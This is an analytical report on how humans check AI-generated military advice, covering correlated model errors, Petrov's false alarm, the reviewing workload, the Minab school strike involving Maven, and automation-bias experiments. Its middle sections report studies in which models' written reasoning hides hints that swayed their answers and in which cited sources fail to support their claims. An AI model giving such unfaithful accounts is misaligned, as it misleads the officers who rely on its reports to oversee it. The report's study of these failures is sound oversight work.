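P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

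Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. In the launcher example, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.05. With independent errors, both sensors wrongly report a launcher for about five of the 9,900 other objects. With a moderate correlation of 0.26, the number rises to about 61. If both sensors still detect 72 real launchers, the chance that an object they both report is a launcher falls from 94 percent to 54 percent, which removes most of the benefit of the radar.

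The figure of 0.26 comes from language models, not sensors. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict on true-or-false claims from its internal activity, and found an average of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Choosing a checker from another family barely helped. With one method of reading the verdicts, it cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another the share rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, as many as 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

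Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models knew the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem. Models also share errors in forecasting, which is closer to an intelligence officer's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters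 at 0.1 to 0.3.

These results weaken a proposal by Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer. Their paper, *Alien Oracles* (2025), starts from field artillery, where a crew fires only when independently calculated firing solutions match. They would have several separately developed AIs work on the same problem, pass on the recommendations on which the AIs agree, and call in a human when they differ. Gun crews can check each other's calculations because the method is known and their errors are mostly unrelated. AIs trained on much the same text don't offer that protection. Disagreement among them is still a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a recommendation is right, and the proposal would pass on to the commander any mistake that all the AIs share.

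Agreement between models does help with some questions. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models and found that when at least three models cited the same work, it existed 95.6 percent of the time. This is probably because models that invent references tend to invent different ones. Agreement is less useful when many models are likely to make the same mistake, as they might when labelling a crane lorry a "launcher".

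A reviewer with only one system can at least test it for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues presented a model with a claim and its opposite separately. An officer could ask whether the vehicle is military and then, in a fresh session, whether it is civilian. If the system answers yes both times, one answer must be wrong. The test takes seconds, but a system that consistently mistakes cranes for launchers will pass it.

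### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov carried out a well-known check of a machine's warning shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. He was on duty at the centre that received warnings from Soviet satellites built to detect American missile launches. A siren sounded and the screen showed a launch, then four more. In the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system gave the alert's reliability as "highest".

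Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer, but he looked for other evidence. A group of radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that he also checked for visual confirmation of a launch. He then doubted that the warning made sense, mainly because, according to Physics Today, he thought the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He was also suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so easily. He reported a malfunction to headquarters, and 23 minutes later nothing had happened. He told TIME that an investigation took six months to find that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

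Petrov's evidence was weaker than this summary suggests. Ground-based radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so an empty radar screen meant little at first. His argument about a barrage depended on a guess about American plans while tension was high and NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. The base rate supported his judgment, because Soviet systems had produced many false alarms and there had never been an American attack.

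Petrov also needed luck. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. The error also happened to look implausible. If the reflections had looked like two hundred launches, his reasoning that a real attack would come as a barrage would have pointed towards a real attack. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting.

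Petrov did well, but contrary to the popular claim, he probably did not prevent a nuclear war alone. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) points out that the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, that at least three levels of command above him would have assessed this one, and that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. A reviewer in a targeting cell may have far fewer people after them to catch a mistake.

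### The time budget

Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, roughly the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war on Iran. If ten reviewers are on duty at all times, they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes, or 14.4 for each recommendation, minus time for meals, briefings and shift changes. Keeping ten reviewers on duty in eight-hour shifts takes at least 30 people.

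The time available to review each recommendation drops quickly under realistic conditions. If a second person reviews every recommendation separately, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes per recommendation. If half of the recommendations arrive within four hours, each recommendation gets 4.8 minutes during the rush, even if only one person reviews it.

Suppose a full check, including a search for evidence from another sensor, takes a reviewer 30 minutes. Ten reviewers can then complete 480 a day. If they first spend four minutes sorting each of the 1,000 recommendations, they have time for about 346 full checks. Either way, more than half of the recommendations must wait or be dropped, unless the commander finds more reviewers or accepts targets that nobody has properly checked. Accepting such targets takes no extra staff or time, so a busy headquarters is likely to gradually start doing so unless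 an order forbids it.

ARI, an American AI policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It also cites a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Tornado jet and the operator had less than ten seconds to decide.

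A five-second minimum pause may let someone stop a weapon that is about to hit the wrong aircraft. It is almost useless for checking a target list, because nobody can open a source and read its date in that time. An officer can also just wait five seconds and click. ARI accepts this and calls the minimum a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. Annett and Giordano propose a rule better suited to advice, which requires human checkpoints when a decision crosses a defined threshold of escalation. The length of the pause could then depend on what is at stake.

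The main objection to checking first is that delay also kills people. In the launcher example, if the unit strikes everything the model flags, it hits 90 launchers and 99 other objects. If it waits for radar confirmation, it hits 72 launchers and five other objects. Waiting spares 94 objects that may have people in or near them, but it leaves 18 launchers that may fire on somebody else. Some of the 72 may also drive away in the meantime.

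The minimum time for checking a recommendation should depend on the target. A crew defending a ship from a missile may have to act on the first warning, so its commander has to do the checking beforehand, through testing and rules about where the weapon may operate. A warehouse will still be there the next day, which leaves more time to check. A commander could therefore set minimum times by type of target and let a named officer shorten them for a stated reason, such as a launcher raising its missile.

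### What scores, explanations and citations can prove

A reviewer with 14 minutes and no second sensor will be tempted to rely on the system's own support for its advice, such as a confidence score, an explanation or, from a language model, a list of citations.

A confidence score is useful only if testers have compared it with actual results. If 94 percent of the vehicles that the model scored at 0.94 were launchers, the score is well calibrated for the test conditions. It may be badly wrong in an area with fewer launchers. Spiro found that the three models' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, and that all three overestimated how often events would happen. A staff officer who asks such a model whether the enemy will attack should expect it to overstate the probability. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.94 does not show which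 six of every 100 labels are wrong.

Explanations are more persuasive and harder to judge. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model switches to the answer suggested by a misleading hint but its written reasoning barely changes.

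Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young has also found that the choice of scoring method can change the rates by almost 13 percentage points. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up the wider evidence as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

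Young found that when the hint was an answer the user seemed to favour, the models acknowledged its influence only 53.9 percent of the time. An officer who types "We think this is a launcher, please confirm" is giving such a hint, and may get back a paragraph about wheelbase and tyre tracks that never mentions it. It is safer to ask "What is this vehicle, and what else could it be?" Using a keyword search, Young also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A product that shows officers only the final answer therefore hides the notes, where the models more often acknowledge a hint.

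Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to check its recommendation, because a reader can't tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's effect by restarting a model from that step many times and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. One remark made no difference to the result, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the size of the effect in military use is unknown.

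Explanations are still useful as a list of things to check. Suppose the system writes that the vehicle arrived at night with two escort trucks. If the reviewer finds the trucks in another sensor's images, they count as evidence, even if something else led the model to its label. If there were no trucks, the reviewer has caught an error. Young cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can help people spot dangerous behaviour even when it is incomplete. Hill and Blair's warning is about reviewers who accept the explanation without checking it. They compare the explanation to the story of Santa Claus, which gives a child a satisfying but false account of where the presents came from.

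Citations are harder to verify than they look, because a reviewer may open one and find a real document on the right subject that does not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that search the web and write reports. Among the leading models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a similar range of 40 to 80 percent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, nearly all of the cited papers existed, but two AI judges estimated that 11 to 16 percent did not support the claim at all, and many others supported only part of it.

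When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited source fell from 79 to 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, and nobody has published such figures for military systems that cite classified reports. Until someone does, an officer shouldn't take a long list of references as a sign of careful work. To check a citation, the officer has to find the sentence in the source that supports the claim. If a summary cites a patrol report for "launcher seen in the yard" and the patrol only reported "heavy vehicle traffic", the citation doesn't support the claim, even though the report is real and about the right yard.

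Software can help with this check, but it also makes mistakes. One automated audit of survey papers reported that 17 percent of their references could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) explains that its authors went back to the original files after a reader asked about the figures, and found that their own audit tool had produced the result. A reviewer should look at the source before rejecting a recommendation that a checking tool has flagged, just as they would before accepting one.

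### Advice that nobody can check item by item

All of this assumes that the recommendation contains a claim that is already true or false. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that much military advice does not. If a model predicts that the enemy will withdraw, or proposes a plan of attack, there is nothing yet to compare its output with. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have none. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false pattern in the data can succeed.

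Pfaff would therefore judge whether the staff and the software together understand their surroundings well enough, and whether they correct themselves as events unfold. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), the monograph behind the commentary, opens with an example in which a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation could be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as an air-defence battery. They then have the model search for radio signals, supply vehicles and communication patterns that would fit either explanation, and revise their view as evidence comes in.

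Soldiers choosing between two explanations need evidence that only one of them predicts, such as emissions from an air-defence radar. If a feint and a hidden battery would both produce more radio traffic, finding that traffic doesn't help them choose. They also need to collect some of the evidence without the model, which may otherwise search only the places its first guess suggests.

Pfaff's distinction is also less sharp in practice, because most plans contain puzzles. Suppose a system proposes crossing a river at dawn on the grounds that the enemy's reserve will stay in the south. The staff can check whether the bridge will carry their vehicles, whether there is enough fuel, and when anyone last saw the reserve in the south. They can't check that it will stay there, but they can write that down as an assumption, decide what sign would show it to be wrong, and assign someone to watch for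 it. They should also ask which plans the system left out.

Learning from feedback works best when mistakes can be reversed. A commander who sends supplies by the wrong road can change the route the next day, but cannot undo a strike. When advice to strike rests on a prediction of the enemy's intentions, the prediction may remain uncertain, but the reviewer can still check the target's identity and who is near it before the strike, since these are present facts.

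## How the checks failed before the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door, and American records still listed it as military. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Many people had the chance to check a recent image of the site, which would very probably have exposed the mistake.

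The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most public information about the checks therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have had reasons to blame another agency or the software. The satellite images are stronger evidence than these officials' accounts.

Counts of the dead differ. By October, Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, counting 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* gives a total of 155, which covers the same groups without the fetus. In July, Cohen's CNN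 report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* still included an earlier figure from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 adults.

### A school in the images and a base in the database

The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base had gone up between 2013 and 2016, and that the nearby watchtowers had disappeared. The building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which found that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017 at the latest. The title of a Reuters report, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, indicates that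 the school was also easy to find online. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school and that its opening date was unclear. The opening date affects how early someone could have caught the error, but by 2026 the signs had been visible for years.

One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

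That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. The DIA is supposed to replace it with a more automated one, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, so if an analyst records a correction in one of them, someone has to remember to enter it again.

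Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". It is unclear what the reviewers looked at. A review without a new image can do harm if it gives the record a more recent date.

The DIA's label then went to US Central Command, whose officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether the DIA held anything newer. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check the target against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Because many officers shared this duty, each could easily assume that another had done it. The same thing happened in 1999, when the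 CIA used outdated maps and gave the military a wrong target in Belgrade. Planners assumed the agency had verified the site, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Staff could have doubted the record without knowing about the 2019 note. CNN reported on July 7 that MIDB and MARS both carried clear warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, so staff did not have to search for them. No one has explained how an entry that staff had reviewed so often came to carry such a warning.

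In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁 (2026) reports for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that CNN's sources also linked the decision to pressure from senior Pentagon officials, who kept pressing for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts had time to update only the targets that seemed to threaten American forces most directly, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were not updated, and some relied on information that was ten years old.

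Updating the launcher targets first was sensible, because launchers move and can kill people within hours. Striking the targets that nobody had updated is much harder to defend, because commanders could have left those for later. They might answer that crews and boats would leave the naval base once the war began. That is a reason to hit the base early, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked which buildings still belonged to it.

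American doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

People would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a reviewer who sees an anomaly at this stage can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. But a reviewer who has only the old image sees nothing unusual, and so has little reason to ask for the comparison that would reveal the change.

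Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed the error, because the lawyers were assessing a naval building that no longer existed.

Bloomberg found that no staff who specialise in preventing civilian casualties reviewed the Minab site. They might have asked what else stood on the block. Under Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut such staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Even a team of ten could not have examined a thousand targets closely in the last few days before the strike, but it could have concentrated on those near homes and schools.

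### Disagreement over Maven

The published accounts differ on how far to blame AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target that planners chose in advance, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that Claude, the language model connected to the Maven Smart System, does not directly create targets.

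Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Maven had played a larger part. Officials involved in the internal review listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts among the causes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record.

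Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The new functions show that such a safeguard was possible, but they do not prove that its absence caused the strike.

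The headlines of Erfan's newsletter and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* present AI as the cause, but the investigators Bloomberg cited named it as one of several causes. O'Connor's summary is closer to the evidence and lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It adds that former officials think the systems largely did what their programmers intended while people struggled to keep up.

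The accounts mostly agree once the origin of the error is separated from the failure to catch it. The wrong label came from a human-maintained database and predated the military's use of Maven for targeting. None of the accounts shows that an algorithm picked out the school. The speed of the operation and the belief that Maven would catch bad data may explain why no one caught the error. Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Semafor's to explain that failure, because they had taken part in the review and spoke months later, although their report is still unpublished.

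Legal commentary in Just Security also raises the possibility that a tool like Maven took in the old label and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". This would be a serious fault in a decision-support system, because an officer would see a ten-year-old judgment on the same clean map as that morning's radar data. Nobody has yet published evidence that this happened. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can "amplify and institutionalize existing failures".

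The belief that Maven would flag old data is a form of automation bias. The staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the data was current, and the usual advice to question a system's recommendations does not address that mistake. A commander's written limits for a tool should therefore list what the tool does not check. At Central Command, a line reading "Maven does not test the age of target records" might have prompted someone to go back to the warnings in MIDB.

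### Which check would have stopped the strike

The following table gives a judgment on each check, assuming that everything else had happened as reported.

| Check | Would it have stopped the strike? | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the 2019 note to the target database | Probably, if someone then corrected the entry | A link between two databases, or an email |
| Looking at a recent image of the building | Almost certainly | An analyst and a few minutes |
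| Holding back targets with out-of-date records | Yes, until someone had updated the record | An order from the commander |
| Comparing the target list with public maps and listings | Probably, if someone read the result | Simple software or a web search |
| Legal review | Not without newer evidence | A lawyer who asked for the date of the last image |
| An alert from Maven | Uncertain, because commanders had bypassed other alerts | A function that Palantir added later |

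Looking at a recent image would have been the most reliable single check, because it did not depend on an analyst having noticed anything in 2019 or on two databases exchanging data. CNN found that an image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed many people apparently playing in the schoolyard. An analyst who compared that image with the label "naval facility" would have had to explain the mismatch.

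Connecting the databases is the obvious fix and should happen, but it would have saved this school only because an analyst had happened to write a note about it. Other old entries presumably had no such note. Someone would also still need the authority and time to decide whether the note was right. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern, which suggests that even a senator on the Armed Services Committee did not know.

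A rule against striking fixed targets with out-of-date records would have had the widest effect. Analysts would have had to look at every such building before commanders could strike it. Most of the software for this already existed, since the databases produced warnings about old records, but those warnings could not delay a strike. Commanders would still need a way to override the rule, for example when a building is about to be used to launch an attack. Each override should name the target and the reason, so that nobody can waive hundreds of warnings at once.

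A rough estimate suggests that analysts could have checked the targets against newer images. If comparing an old image with a new one takes an analyst ten minutes, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Checking 3,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces hit in the first days, would take 63 people one shift. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the imagery agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would need much longer, but planners had more than one shift. Twenty-five Democratic senators pointed out in a July 13 letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (U.S. Senate, 2026).

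Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. If he is right, the analysts may have been there but lacked the right training.

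More AI could have helped. Albergotti argues that software would be unlikely to make this error, because it can compare many images and search public information faster than people can. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a tool would probably have found the school, but it would also have produced false alarms for every shop or clinic that appears near a base on a public map. Those alarms would have gone to the same people who were too busy to deal with the warnings from MIDB.

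The case for less AI is weaker, though it has some merit. American forces made similar mistakes before Maven was involved in targeting, as the Belgrade strike shows. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. A slower system would not have corrected the label, but it might have forced commanders to shorten the first day's target list, and they might have started by cutting targets that were too unimportant to update. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often came from assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that "simply copies current military tasks", he said, "can speed up that type of error".

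### Feasible precautions and criminal liability

Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the Minab strike with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The building could not move, the United States could photograph the area freely, and the change was visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the reported use of outdated intelligence. Joint Publication 3-60, the US military's targeting manual, also requires current data and a review of all available sources, so officers may not simply accept a label from a database.

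The United States chose the date of the attack, and commanders knew, or could have read on their screens, that the records needed renewal. These facts weaken a possible defense of the commanders, that the opening of a war leaves little time or staff for checking.

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilian objects, but the United States interprets it as allowing for honest and reasonable mistakes. Whether this mistake was reasonable again depends on whether officers should have relied on an old label.

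A breach of the law of war is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally attacked a civilian object. The United States has not joined the treaty. According to Just Security, a mistake based on stale data falls well short of this standard, and a commander's liability would be hard to prove without evidence of a specific warning that the label was wrong. The warnings CNN later reported do not quite provide that evidence, because they were about the age of records rather than whether a building was a school. Erfan mentions a United Nations finding that the strike likely meets the legal definition of a war crime. That finding conflicts with Just Security's view unless the UN had evidence that someone knew the target was civilian, or applied a lower standard of fault.

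Just Security considers dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty to update or verify the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. They would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The bypassed warnings would help prove knowledge. With so many people involved, it would be harder to prove whose duty it was, which is a practical reason to name one person to verify each target.

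Just Security counts three hits on the school compound and raises another legal question, whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. A teacher who survived recalled that the second missile came less than a minute later. If so, nobody had time to reconsider, and the decision to fire several missiles was made during planning. But a Red Crescent doctor said staff moved children to a prayer room and called parents between the hits, which would have taken longer.

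### The investigation that Congress has not seen

A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard procedure for determining what a strike hit and what it did. Their findings indicated that the United States was responsible.

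In the third stage, analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the separate investigation under an outside general was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources thought both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with service members, so officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. Lewis told Newsweek that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

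The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official who spoke to Cohen said the delay since then came from having to examine failures that went back years. The 25 senators asked for the complete report, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a recurrence and a briefing, all by July 20. Kaine then asked seven questions and set a deadline of August 14. The findings were still secret at the time of the September hearing in Washington, where critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

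Investigators could determine from the databases when staff last changed the Minab entry, which warnings it carried and who approved the target anyway. Other commands use the same databases and need those answers to find out how many of their own targets have since been converted to other uses. Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report," and investigators may indeed never establish what every officer knew.

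## Keeping human reviewers from accepting or rejecting advice by habit

Reviewers who have the time and evidence to check a recommendation may still decide out of habit. Some show automation bias, accepting advice because the system is usually right. Others show algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment because they remember the system's last mistake.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
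|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Lost benefit, typical of algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Error of commission, typical of automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. The table doesn't cover errors of omission because they involve no advice to follow or reject. The Central Command staff who reportedly relied on Maven to flag the outdated Minab record made an error of omission.

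A single mistake does not prove that a reviewer accepts or rejects advice by habit. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 85 percent of the time, the reviewer would make fewer mistakes by always following the system. A good reviewer makes fewer still by working out which 5 percent of the system's recommendations to reject.

Improving the software can make it harder to keep reviewers from accepting its advice by habit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. It also notes that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. That may be why international statements on military AI warn more about automation bias than about officers who ignore good advice.

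### The nine-country experiment

Two experiments with the same task provide the most direct evidence on these habits in a military setting. The first, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) and published in a journal in 2024, covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and were told after each one whether they were right.

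Ten more aircraft followed, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After the participant answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

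People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more inclined to defer to it.

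But the curve counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the 25 percent is not an error rate. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale where the highest score was 0.86. Participants who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice, about 18 percent of the time for those who got all five practice aircraft right, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

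### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

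The error rates come only from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Result in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All, whether the advice was right or wrong |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% | All, whether the advice was right or wrong |
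| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only those with wrong advice |

The 3.9 percent is 20 of 516 rounds, and the 9.0 percent is 143 of 1,592. Kahn and colleagues do not state what these totals include, but the design makes it fairly clear. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The total of 516 must therefore include rounds with right advice, in which nobody could make this error. Excluding those rounds roughly halves the totals and doubles the rates, to about 7.8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. The adjusted figures, which also allow for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, are almost the same.

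Cadets who received wrong advice changed to the wrong answer about one time in 12, while civilians did so more than one time in six. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues classify the 44.4 and 45.1 percent as algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The figures cannot support that conclusion, because they seem to include everyone whose first answer was already right, and these participants kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so these participants probably make up a large part of the 44.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Ignoring the advice was also reasonable in this experiment, since the advice was right only half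 the time, although the participants had no way of knowing that.

Cadets in the experiment changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Civilians hardly reacted to the description. Relying on such a description is sensible only if it is true. The advisers were wrong equally often under both descriptions, and an officer who reads "extensively tested" in a supplier's brochure could be misled in the same way.

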